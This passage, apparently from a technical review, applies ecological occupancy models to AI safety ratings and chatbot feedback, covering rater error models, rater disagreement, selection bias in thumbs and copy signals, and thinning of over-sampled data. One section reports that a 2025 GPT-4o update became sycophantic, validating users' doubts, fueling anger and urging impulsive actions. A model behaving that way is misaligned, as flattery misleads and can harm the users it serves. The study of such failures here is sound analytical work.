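In *Determining Occurrence Dynamics when False Positives Occur*, published two years after the frog paper, Miller, Nichols and colleagues extended the approach to changes over time. They studied gray wolves in northern Montana from 2007 to 2010, using sightings that deer and elk hunters reported in telephone surveys. Radio collars provided confirmed locations for some packs. The team divided the region into cells of 600 km², about the size of a pack's territory, and treated each week of the five-week rifle season as a visit.

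In poor habitat, the model that allowed for false positives estimated that packs occupied at most 4% of cells, with little change over the years. The basic model, which ignored false positives, gave estimates three to six times as high and suggested that wolves were spreading quickly. It also overstated turnover, or how often packs appeared in or disappeared from a cell. There was no complete map of the packs to check the estimates against, but other research also suggested that wolves were running out of suitable habitat.

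More hunting led to more false reports as well as more true ones. In the most heavily hunted areas, the chance of a false report in an empty cell was above 50% each week, or about 97% over the season. For safety labels, this is a reason to let reading time affect the false-flag rate as well as the detection rate. Otherwise a topic could seem to become more dangerous after a new release only because raters spent longer on it.

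The study treated a cell as occupied only if it had an established pack, so a hunter's correct report of a lone wolf passing through counted as a "false positive." Similarly, a safety rater may notice a real problem that the developer's definition of harm leaves out.

### Error rates for each rater

Medical statisticians developed a similar model long before ecologists did. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answer. The model gives each observer a table of error rates, which lists the chance of each recorded answer for each possible true answer.

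The algorithm uses the current error rates to estimate the probability that each possible answer is the true one, then uses those probabilities to update the error rates. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Researchers have since used the model widely on labels from crowdworkers.

Dawid and Skene's model and Royle and Link's model both infer a hidden class from repeated, imperfect labels. For harmful-or-harmless labels, Royle and Link's basic version is the special case of Dawid and Skene's model in which all raters share the same two error rates. Ecologists mainly want to estimate the share of sites that a species occupies, and they add covariates to explain occupancy and detection. Dawid and Skene's model is more useful for judging individual items and raters, but it requires a record of which rater gave each label.

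In the first example, 1% of outputs are harmful. If all three raters have the same error rates, an output that only one of them flags has about an 11% chance of being harmful. That chance rises to 56% if the rater who flagged it wrongly flags only one harmless output in 1,000, and falls to 2.5% if that rater wrongly flags one in twenty.

*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) argues that the Dawid-Skene model accounts for differences between raters but does not reproduce important patterns in real ratings. The paper adds differences in how hard items are to judge. Ecologists have also begun to model individual volunteers. *Correcting misclassification errors in crowdsourced ecological data* (2020) estimates the abilities of people who classify images of coral, and reports more precise results than a simpler weighted model. The extra parameters make the model harder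 to identify, so it needs outside assumptions about some of their values.

None of these models can show that each answer has a single correct label. Suppose 70 of 100 raters accept answers that change the subject after a harmful question, while 30 always flag them. The Dawid-Skene model would probably estimate a high false-flag rate for the 30, even though they apply their rule consistently.

### What raters disagree about

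DICES, a safety dataset from 2023, has enough ratings per item to study this kind of disagreement. One part contains 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. Each of 123 people rated every conversation, giving 43,050 ratings, and safety experts supplied reference labels.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, use DICES to look for three causes of disagreement. Raters may misunderstand the task, the safety policy may be unclear, or people may hold different values. Better training could fix the first problem and clearer wording could fix the second, but the third requires deciding whose values should count.

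The annotator policy model approximates the rules behind each rater's labels. A language model first helps to build a list of concepts, such as a mention of a weapon or a chatbot changing the subject. Software marks which concepts each text contains. A simple model then learns which concepts or combinations of concepts lead each rater to choose "unsafe." This model predicts "safe" unless it finds evidence of harm, so analysts can compare raters by listing the rules that apply to one but not another.

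Oesterling and colleagues validated the method mainly on five AI models acting as raters. The abstract reports accuracy above 80%, but accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% on one safety dataset and from 74% to 80% on another. The version with explicit rules caught only 47–78% of unsafe labels on the first dataset and 48–62% on the second.

In a controlled test, the team told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference. The team also edited texts to remove the concepts that seemed to cause an "unsafe" label. The method and the AI raters agreed on most of the edited texts, although some edits only added a disclaimer. These tests suggest that the method can find simple, consistent rules, but they provide less evidence that it can recover the rules of individual people, whose judgments may be less consistent.

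On DICES, Oesterling and colleagues compared each person's rules with rules learned from the experts' labels. Some people flagged conversations where the user said something harmful but the chatbot responded safely. The instructions told them to judge only the chatbot's response, so the team calls this a misunderstanding. Others flagged responses that changed the subject instead of refusing, or that asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The team attributes these flags to unclear policy.

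Groups of raters also differed from one another. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest. Most Millennials called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot appeared to recommend tea for a cough. Raters with a college education labeled this unsafe, but those with a high school education or less labeled it safe. Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

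These are group tendencies, and the team does not claim that age or education caused them. With only 350 conversations, some distinctive rules could also arise by chance. Shuffling people between groups and seeing how often equally distinctive rules appear would help test this.

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the method shows what raters disagree about but not why. A rater who flags a whole conversation may have misread the instructions, or understood them and objected to the chatbot's friendly tone. The researchers decide which explanation fits.

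### When a dissenting label is an error

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have: extension, evidence and authority. Whether a developer may treat dissent as error depends on the raters' role. Raters in the evidence role can provide evidence about facts or about a community's views. The examples in the table are Coyne's, and the last column applies the distinction to dissenting labels.

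| Role | Example question | Is a dissenting label an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Yes, if the designers would have answered differently |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Possibly, but the majority may be the side that is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | No, if raters give their own views, because the split is what the developer wants to measure |
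| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer? | No; the dissenter can lose the vote without being mistaken |

A model with one hidden truth suits only the first two rows, and each needs a different source of confirmed labels. When raters extend the designers' judgment, the designers can supply the correct answers themselves. When raters provide evidence about a fact, confirmation has to come from outside, for example from a medical reference. Developers can't dismiss a rater's evidence just because they disagree with it.

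Even on factual questions, a flag raised by only one rater may be correct. Coyne notes that people in a particular social position may anticipate harms that outsiders overlook. A majority vote would discard their flag, while the basic occupancy model would treat it as correct. A false-positive model with some confirmed labels could instead estimate how often such flags are right.

When raters serve in the authority role, removing those who disagree undermines the reason for consulting them. Coyne similarly argues that agreement scores suit tasks with a shared standard but not tasks where raters represent a divided public. Averaging their answers raises a separate problem about the choice of weights.

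Many projects don't tell raters which role they have. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs, and Coyne argues that a rater could judge this by company policy, community standards or personal opinion. Some disagreement may therefore come from raters answering different questions. Coyne recommends splitting broad labels into separate tasks. A developer could ask one set of raters whether an answer gives a dangerous dose and a different set whether it is offensive, then apply an error model only to the ratings of dangerous doses.

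### Answers made up on the spot

Respecting a dissenting view assumes the rater has one. People construct some answers on the spot, and Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of survey research showing that people also answer questions on which they have no opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers. One person rated the same reply to "Hello", a greeting with an offer of help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The team found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had constructed one on the spot in 32%. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't measure how common such ratings are in the whole dataset.

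The team also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared each person's ratings of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings differed by at most 15 points in 71% of comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The comparison used only three pairs of prompts, but it shows that even ratings of serious harm can depend on wording.

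An unstable answer can still contain information. Someone who chooses answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that developers can reasonably train on it. But when someone answers randomly about a greeting, there is no preference to learn.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half, so removing inconsistent raters would raise the measured level of harm. Developers couldn't easily screen for inconsistency in advance, because demographic and psychological traits explained little of it.

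Asking raters to judge the same item again can reveal unstable answers, but it can't separate a misunderstanding from a difference in values. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be as consistent as one who always takes it to mean "supportive." For safety labels, a developer could clarify the policy, then ask raters whether each disputed output breaks the written rule and whether they personally consider it harmful. If raters agree about the rule but still disagree about the harm, better instructions won't remove the disagreement.

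## Correcting for users who choose whether to give feedback

Developers can ask a paid rater to judge an output again, but a chatbot's users decide whether to react, and each reply usually gets at most one reaction.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

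The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

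None of this shows that selection bias caused the problem. The people who click may enjoy flattery more than silent users do, or most users might have rated the flattering answers highly if asked. Correcting for selection would help only in the first case, and OpenAI gave no response rates that could help distinguish the two. Before the launch, it tested the model on a small number of users, but such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results were good, and OpenAI launched the model even though some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off.

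### Preference times action

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct for users who stay silent. They study implicit feedback, meaning things users do for their own reasons, such as copying an answer. Their method, ImplicitRM, starts from a simple equation:

observed feedback = preference × action

Preference is 1 if the answer satisfied the user and 0 if it didn't. Action is 1 if the user was ready to give feedback and 0 otherwise. These two variables define four groups.

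| Group | Satisfied? | Ready to act? | Copies the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

The last three groups look identical in the logs. Training a reward model to score every uncopied answer as bad would penalize answers that satisfied silent users. It would also penalize casual conversation more than factual answers, because people often copy a useful factual answer but rarely copy conversation, even when they enjoyed it.

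ImplicitRM feeds the same embedding of the prompt and answer to two small neural networks. One estimates the chance that the answer satisfied the user (ψ in occupancy models), and the other estimates the chance that the user was ready to act (p in occupancy models).

Each round of training has two steps. The first calculates how likely an uncopied answer is to belong to each of the three silent groups. Suppose the current estimates are ψ = 0.6 and p = 0.5. The chance that the user doesn't copy the answer is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the chance that the user is satisfied but passive is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. An uncopied answer therefore has a 43% chance (0.3/0.7) of belonging to the positive and passive group, and a 29% chance of belonging to each of the two negative groups.

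The second step adjusts the preference network as if there were a 43% chance that the silent user was satisfied, and the action network as if there were a 29% chance that the user was ready to act. Training then repeats both steps with the new estimates, much like Dawid and Skene's algorithm for observer errors.

### Results with simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets in which every answer already had a rating. They split the ratings into good and bad at the median, hid some of the good ones to imitate silent users, and trained reward models on what remained. They measured how well each model predicted the true labels of test answers. The table shows R², the share of the variation in those labels that the model explains. The naive method treats all silence as dissatisfaction.

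| Dataset | Naive method | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, although another method, SelectMix, had a smaller average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM's gain over the naive method was largest when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when 10% of good answers received feedback and about 0.10 when 90% did.

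The team also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train language models. An AI judge rated 92.6% of one model's responses to a set of adversarial prompts as safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 83.8% with the naive method.

No real users took part, and the simulation left out the problem that motivated the method. According to the paper's appendix, the chance of giving feedback depended only on whether an answer was good, and the researchers adjusted the amount of feedback by hiding good ratings at random. Factual answers and casual conversation of equal quality were therefore equally likely to get feedback.

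When Wang and colleagues froze the action network in one experiment, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.787 to 0.646. They conclude that users' readiness to act varies between answers. But R² may also have fallen because the frozen network had the wrong overall rate.

### Why copies alone cannot separate satisfaction from silence

The logs show only how often users copy each kind of answer. That rate is ψ × p, so ImplicitRM is in effect an occupancy model with one visit per site, and copies are as ambiguous as thumbs-down clicks. A 10% copy rate could mean that 20% of answers are satisfying and half of satisfied users copy them (ψ = 0.2, p = 0.5), or that 50% are satisfying and a fifth of satisfied users copy them (ψ = 0.5, p = 0.2).

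ImplicitRM's training steps don't resolve this. Starting from ψ = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the first step calculates that 11% of silent users were satisfied. Adding them to the 10% of all users who copied gives 20% of all users, so the estimate of ψ stays at 0.2. Starting from ψ = 0.5 and p = 0.2, the same step calculates that 44% of silent users were satisfied. With those who copied, that makes 50% of all users, so the estimate stays at 0.5.

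The training equations don't determine which of the two networks learns satisfaction, because both networks have the same inputs and the equations stay the same if one swaps preference and action.

Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would use if they knew every user's preference. The proof assumes that the probabilities of belonging to the four groups are already correct. In the example, the proof would hold whether the true figure was 11% or 44%, but it doesn't show that training would find the true figure.

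The simulation may have made this easier than it is in practice. Every answer was either good or bad, and all good answers had the same chance of feedback. A model could do well by learning which answers ever receive feedback and labeling those good. Real users disagree about the same answer, so a low copy rate could mean that few people liked it or that few people copy that kind of text.

Some conclusions require only the product of how often users are satisfied and how often satisfied users give feedback. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) explains that presence-only records can show how a species is distributed across places without showing how abundant it is overall. Similarly, if users copy one style of answer 12% of the time and another 6% of the time, the first satisfies users twice as often, provided satisfied users are equally likely to copy both. This may be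 enough to rank two answers to the same prompt, but equal likelihood of copying would be a poor assumption when comparing a block of code with a few words of encouragement.

### What ecologists assume when they have one visit

Ecologists have argued for years about whether one visit can be enough. Lele, Moreno and Bayne (2012), in *Dealing with detection error in site occupancy surveys*, proposed estimating occupancy from a single survey, which would save money and make old records usable. Sólymos and Lele (2015), in *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods*, later set out the conditions:

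- Some variable must affect detection but not occupancy, or the reverse, so that the analyst can tell the two apart.
- At least one variable in the model must be continuous, such as time or distance, rather than a set of categories.
- The analyst must know the general form of the curve that links the variables to detection or occupancy, and the curve must be of a suitable kind.

A chatbot company could try to meet the first two conditions by randomly varying the size of the copy button, which should affect whether users copy an answer but not whether it satisfied them. The third condition is harder to meet. Suppose the copy rate rises with the size of the button and levels off at 10%. Then 10% of answers are satisfying if every satisfied user copies when the button is large enough, but 20% are if only half of satisfied users would ever copy anything. A model that uses a standard logistic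 curve for copying would estimate 10% in both cases, because the curve has a ceiling of 100%.

*Estimates from non-replicated population surveys rely on critical assumptions* (2015) shows that single-visit estimates depend on knowing the form of the curve and the range of detection probabilities. In reply, Sólymos and Lele accept that their method fails when the maximum detection probability is unknown, but argue that such cases are rare in practice and that every statistical method relies on assumptions.

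For chatbots, a ceiling below 100% seems likely, because many people never click feedback buttons. Sólymos and Lele also acknowledge that yes-or-no data contain so little information that separating occupancy from detection is extremely difficult, even when the conditions hold. Analysts may need to add a penalty to keep the estimates stable, and there is no clear general way to choose a good one.

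In *A Statistical Investigation of Species Distribution Models*, Stoudt calls this kind of result "artificial identifiability." The chosen formula determines the answer, as it did in Royle's estimates for tree swallows.

To check whether a model can separate ψ from p, one can simulate data with known values of both and fit the model to each simulated dataset, as in *Evaluating multi-season occupancy models with autocorrelation fitted to heterogeneous datasets* (2025). If the estimates form one tight cluster around the true values on a plot, the model can probably separate the two. A long ridge suggests that it can estimate only their product. Two clusters suggest two competing solutions, as when ImplicitRM's networks swap roles. The check can't show whether real users behave like the simulated ones.

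Ecologists also look for outside evidence of effort. In *Modelling Invasive Insect Spread with Citizen Science Data*, Zheng, Saber and colleagues model eight invasive insects using iNaturalist sightings, which record no absences. They use the total number of insect records in each area and period to measure how actively people were looking. In their model, the chance of detecting a species rises with this effort but can level off below 100%. The model compensates for the missing absences by linking each area to its own past and to neighboring areas, so a species that was in an area last year is likely to still be there.

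A company could similarly use a person's clicks on other answers to estimate how readily they click. This is untested, and it would go wrong if frequent clickers are also easier to please. Past satisfaction is also a weaker predictor of satisfaction with the next answer than last year's insect numbers are of this year's.

### Treating similar answers as repeat visits

An analyst could also treat each group of similar prompts as a site and each user's reaction as a visit. Ecologists call the equivalent method space-for-time substitution, because visits to different places replace repeat visits to one place.

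In *Considerations for fitting occupancy models to data from eBird*, Hochachka, Ruiz-Gutierrez and Johnston (2023) examined whether eBird records suit this approach. They found that, on average, observers had not chosen places that represented the surrounding habitat, so the substitution would bias estimates of occupancy. A company can avoid much of this problem by including silent users in each group, because its logs cover every reply, but an outside researcher who has only the rated replies can't do this.

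Even with complete logs, grouping may not solve the problem. Almost every group contains some satisfying answers, so ψ would be near 1, as with prompts that get a new answer for each rater. The detection probability would then still be the share of satisfying answers multiplied by the chance that satisfied users act.

*Ignoring species availability biases occupancy estimates in single-scale occupancy models* describes a similar confusion in wildlife surveys. Most applications of occupancy models don't separate the chance that an animal is available for detection during a visit from the chance that an observer then detects it.

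Showing the same saved answer to many users solves the problem only for properties that are the same for every user. If an answer gives the wrong drug dose, it is wrong for everyone, so each user's report counts as a visit to the same site. Satisfaction can differ from user to user, so if 100 people read the same answer, the analyst has 100 sites with one visit each.

Several signals from one person about one answer would be closer to true repeat visits. A satisfied user might copy the answer, click thumbs-up and write "thanks." But these signals are unlikely to be independent, since people who click buttons may also be more likely to say thanks. The model would then underestimate how many satisfied users stayed silent, just as it underestimates harms when some are much harder to notice than others.

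Adding large numbers of clicks to a small set of repeated judgments is also risky. In simulations by Hochachka and colleagues, adding single visits to repeated ones made occupancy estimates more precise only when the detection probability was high. When it was low, the extra records made the bias worse. In-product feedback usually resembles the low-probability case because few users respond.

### Estimating satisfaction from thumbs

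Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are more informative than copies because they also let users express dissatisfaction. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) uses these ratings to estimate the share of a chatbot's answers that are satisfactory.

The method has three stages. The first groups the prompts into topics using text embeddings. A statistical model then estimates how often users in each topic give feedback and how often that feedback is positive, pulling the estimates for topics with few clicks toward the average. The last stage weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of the clicks, so coding questions no longer dominate the estimate if they receive most of the clicks but make up a small part of the conversations.

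The basic version assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to click. More elaborate versions give the two groups different response rates, and two of these let the rates vary by topic.

All the versions are Bayesian, so each starts from a prior, a range of values that the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. A weak prior allows almost any value, while an informed prior favors particular ones. The informed version uses a prior that favors a response rate of about 7% among satisfied users and a rate about 2.5 times as high among dissatisfied users. Its prior on quality is as weak as in the other versions.

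Morandi and Viswanathan tested these methods on 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts with four answers each. They counted an answer as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10, which gave a true satisfaction rate of 62.5%. They then simulated clicks in which satisfied users responded 2–12% of the time, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users were more likely to respond, up to a maximum ratio that varied between tests. The table shows each estimate's error in percentage points.

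| Maximum ratio of response rates, dissatisfied to satisfied | Plain average of clicks | Basic version | Separate rates by topic, weak priors | Separate rates by topic, informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3:1 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10:1 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30:1 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The informed version was off by 4 to 13 points across the range. The paper's abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but in the detailed results the error is as low as 2.5 points. The abstract's figure of 22 to 33 points for versions with weak priors applies only to the 10:1 setting.

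When both groups were equally likely to respond, the informed version did worse than the plain average because its priors assumed a difference that wasn't there. The basic version did very well in that case, but reweighting by topic couldn't correct a difference in response rates within each topic.

The team repeated the 10:1 test with 50 random sets of simulated clicks. The informed version's 95% interval contained the true value every time, but it was typically about 40 percentage points wide. In the main test, the interval ran from 38% to 72%, too wide for a company to tell whether most users were satisfied.

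The topic software also labeled 49% of the conversations as noise because they didn't belong to any dense group, and the analysis dropped them. Morandi and Viswanathan defend this as a way to avoid unreliable estimates for tiny topics. For a company, however, dropping these conversations would change the target population from all conversations to those on common topics.

GPT-4's scores are also only a stand-in for user satisfaction, as the paper acknowledges. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that using feedback resolved more of the errors in a model's answers, yet AI judges often preferred the versions made without it. A method that recovers an AI judge's scores may therefore miss part of what users care about.

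### Why the priors carry the result

Let q be the share of satisfactory answers, r₊ the response rate of satisfied users and r₋ the response rate of dissatisfied users. The company sees two numbers:

thumbs-up clicks per conversation = q × r₊

thumbs-down clicks per conversation = (1 − q) × r₋

Morandi and Viswanathan point out that these are two equations with three unknowns. If 5% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, every row of this table fits those figures exactly.

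| Ratio of r₋ to r₊ | r₊ | r₋ | Share satisfactory (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 30% | 67% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 40% | 75% |

The priors determine which rows count as plausible. In the UltraFeedback test they were well informed, since 7% is the midpoint of the simulated range of 2–12%, and the paper says its authors calibrated that value for the simulator. The test therefore shows that a company could estimate satisfaction fairly well if it already had a good idea of its users' response rates, but not that it could find out those rates.

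Checking how well a model fits the clicks also would not reveal a wrong prior. The basic and informed versions were nearly tied on a standard measure of how well they predict the clicks in each topic, although one missed the true quality by 26 points and the other by eight. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend against choosing a correction mainly by this measure.

Weak priors can also affect a model's conclusions. *Is non-informative Bayesian analysis appropriate for wildlife management* (2015) simulated surveys of 30 sites with two visits each and fitted the same occupancy model in two mathematically equivalent forms. Supposedly non-informative priors led to different conclusions in the two forms.

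### Whether a dashboard can supply the response rates

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that a company can set the informed priors from the click counts on its own dashboard, without knowing which users were satisfied. But the dashboard shows thumbs-up clicks as a share of all conversations, while the prior on r₊ concerns the share of satisfied users who click. To convert the first share into the second, the company would have to divide by q, which is what it wants to estimate.

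They acknowledge this and suggest assuming that q is about 50%. With 5% thumbs-up and 10% thumbs-down, this assumption gives response rates of 10% and 20%. Putting those rates back into the equations gives a quality of 50%, the original guess. A guess of 70% would give rates of about 7% and 33%, which would in turn give an estimate of 70%.

Morandi and Viswanathan deny that this is circular. They calculate that if the true quality were anywhere from 30% to 70%, r₊ would be between 7% and 17% and the ratio between 0.9 and 4.7. Both ranges extend beyond the main bands of their priors, which they give as roughly 4–11% and 1.4–4.6, although they describe the ranges as comfortably inside those bands. Wider priors would cover more possibilities but would also widen the final interval.

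They also cite industry surveys that put the ratio of negative to positive feedback between 1.5 and 6. That ratio has the same problem, because it depends on both how good a product is and how readily its users complain. A product with many dissatisfied customers could have a high ratio even if everyone were equally likely to respond.

Response rates may also change after an update. Morandi and Viswanathan expect their priors to carry over between model versions as long as the feedback buttons don't change. But a friendlier model might make satisfied users more willing to click thumbs-up without increasing the number of satisfied users. Suppose users are satisfied in 60% of conversations before and after an update, but the share of satisfied users who click thumbs-up rises from 7% to 9%. Thumbs-up clicks would rise from 4.2% to 5.4% of conversations. An analyst who still assumed a 7% response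 rate would wrongly conclude that satisfaction had risen from 60% to 77%.

Morandi and Viswanathan advise companies to vary the priors and see how much the estimate changes. If plausible priors give very different estimates, the data don't contain enough information to choose between them. In the dashboard example, ratios from 1 to 6 allow any satisfaction rate from 33% to 75%. Narrowing that range would require evidence about users who gave no feedback, for example from a random follow-up survey.

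## Thinning over-sampled prompts and outputs

A developer can easily see when a dataset contains too many ratings of one kind, though they may know little about users who never respond. Ecologists similarly get too many records from popular birding spots, and many of them thin the data, deleting records from these areas so that those spots count for less. Thinning is easy, but tests on wildlife data suggest it often fails to help. Developers already delete near-duplicate prompts, but using thinning to correct bias in human feedback is still a proposal.

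### Two ways to thin

Distance-based thinning leaves no two records closer together than a distance the analyst chooses. Aiello-Lammens, Boria and colleagues (2019) provide a widely used program for this, spThin, which they document in *Functions for Spatial Thinning of Species Occurrence Records*. Its source code follows these steps:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of records.
2. Count how many neighbors each record has within the chosen distance.
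3. Delete the record with the most neighbors, choosing at random if there is a tie.
4. Update the counts and repeat until no two records are too close.
5. Run the whole process several times and rank the results by how many records they keep.

Suppose three sightings lie along a road at 0, 6 and 12 km, and the minimum distance is 10 km. The middle sighting has two neighbors within 10 km and the others have one each, so the program deletes the middle one and keeps both ends. If it had deleted an end first, the other two would still have been too close, and only one sighting would have been left.

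spThin breaks ties at random, so its results can vary between runs. Its worked example thins 201 records of the Caribbean spiny pocket mouse so that those remaining are at least 10 km apart. Of 100 runs, 43 kept 124 records, 47 kept 123 and 10 kept 122.

Grid-based thinning divides the map into equal cells and keeps a fixed number of records from each, usually at random. It is faster than comparing pairs of records, but two records on either side of a cell boundary can both be kept even if they are very close together. *GeoThinneR* (Mestre-Tomás, 2026) offers both methods and lets analysts thin each species separately or choose which records to keep first. A developer could similarly thin the ratings for each type of harm separately and prioritize those a specialist has checked.

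Comparing every pair becomes impractical with large datasets. When Mestre-Tomás tried spThin on 80,163 tuna records, it ran out of memory on a computer with 128 GB. GeoThinneR handled them by searching for neighbors more efficiently in three dimensions. Text embeddings typically have hundreds of dimensions, which makes this kind of search much harder.

### Choosing cells and distances for feedback

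With feedback data, the cells could be topics, raters or weeks.

| Cell | What thinning would limit | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The influence of common requests, such as coding | Variety within a broad topic |
| Rater | The influence of the most active raters | Their ratings of outputs that nobody else judged |
| Week | The rush of ratings after a release | Ratings of a model that was available only briefly |

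eBird's guide for analysts describes a similar use of time. It recommends working in periods of a week or more, because people submit more checklists at weekends, and subsampling the data to even out longer-term growth in participation.

The analyst also has to decide whether to thin outputs or individual judgments. Thinning outputs and keeping every judgment of those that remain is safer. If three raters judged the same output, removing two of their judgments as duplicates would discard data that an occupancy model needs to estimate how many harms raters miss.

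For distance-based thinning, analysts can compare text embeddings using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, used a similar procedure to prepare its prompts. It removed exact duplicates, grouped the remaining prompts using a similarity threshold of 0.70, and kept one from each group.

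### What an embedding treats as a duplicate

Two texts can be close together in an embedding and still mean opposite things. In an example from *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026), one person's statement that something should be legal has a similarity of 0.87 with a version that changes "legal" to "illegal" and reverses the argument, but only 0.82 with a statement that makes the original argument in different words.

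With a threshold of 0.85, thinning would treat the opposing statement, but not the agreeing one, as a duplicate of the original. A threshold of 0.80 would treat both as duplicates, and a threshold of 0.90 would treat neither as a duplicate. These thresholds don't carry over to other embedding models, which may score the same texts quite differently.

Blair and colleagues generated 875 sets of statements like these and tested four embedding models. The best model placed the statement that agreed with the original closer to it in 48.3% of cases, and the others did so in 26.7%, 8.2% and 6.3%. With statements that people had rated or voted on, the same models placed the one a person preferred closer to that person's own written view 58–65% of the time. The team designed the 875 sets to be difficult, so the low scores don't measure how often thinning would go wrong with ordinary prompts.

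Safety data may contain many difficult cases, however, because a single detail can make an answer dangerous. Advice to clean a bath with bleach and water differs by one word from advice to use bleach and vinegar, which together produce toxic chlorine gas. If thinning keeps only the first answer, a reward model may never learn to penalize the second.

Retraining the embedding model helps only partly. After Blair and colleagues trained one model on similar examples, the agreeing statement scored 0.81 and the opposing one 0.79. The order is now right, but the scores are too close for a threshold to separate them reliably. Adjusting the embedding with people's votes on the topic separated the two statements clearly, at 0.99 and −0.74, but a developer would need votes for every topic.

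A simpler safeguard is to thin flagged and unflagged outputs separately, so that a harmless answer can't replace a harmful one. But this can distort the apparent rate of harm. If a developer keeps all 100 flagged outputs and thins 9,900 unflagged ones to 900, the flagged share rises from 1% to 10%.

### Tests on wildlife data

Thinning made little difference in Johnston and colleagues' comparison of ways to prepare eBird data. They note that they had plenty of data from a wide range of habitats, and that the birds' relationship with habitat was similar across the region. They expect thinning to matter more for estimating population trends, or where that relationship varies from place to place.

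Ten Caten and Dallas (2023), in *Thinning occurrence points does not improve species distribution model performance*, ran a broader test on 436 real mammal species and 500 simulated ones, using four modeling methods. They compared each thinned dataset with one from which they had randomly deleted the same number of records, to test whether thinning does anything beyond shrinking the dataset.

Thinned and randomly reduced datasets generally performed about equally well, and both usually did worse than the full data. The table shows how much thinning reduced AUC for one of the methods, MaxEnt. AUC is the chance that a model scores a place with a recorded sighting above a randomly chosen comparison place, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

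| Thinning distance | Real species | Simulated, clustered records | Simulated, randomly placed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest (16 km for real species) | 0.067 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 32 km | 0.099 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| 64 km | 0.152 | 0.058 | 0.008 |
| Longest (128 km for real species) | 0.229 | 0.155 | 0.034 |

The distances for simulated species are rough equivalents on an artificial map. Performance fell more for clustered records, which thinning is supposed to fix, than for randomly placed ones. The results for real species are weaker evidence because the test records came from the same uneven data as the training records. A model could therefore score well partly by learning where people look for mammals. The results for simulated species avoid some of this problem because the team tested those models on separately sampled records.

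Choosing a better thinning distance may not solve the problem. Lamboley and Fourcade (2024), in *No optimal spatial filtering distance for mitigating sampling bias*, simulated two species in Europe, one that tolerates many climates and one that tolerates few. They drew samples of 20, 200 and 2,000 records, introduced different kinds of bias, and tried thinning distances up to 1,000 km. They expected accuracy to rise with distance and then fall as thinning removed too much information, but no setting produced that pattern.

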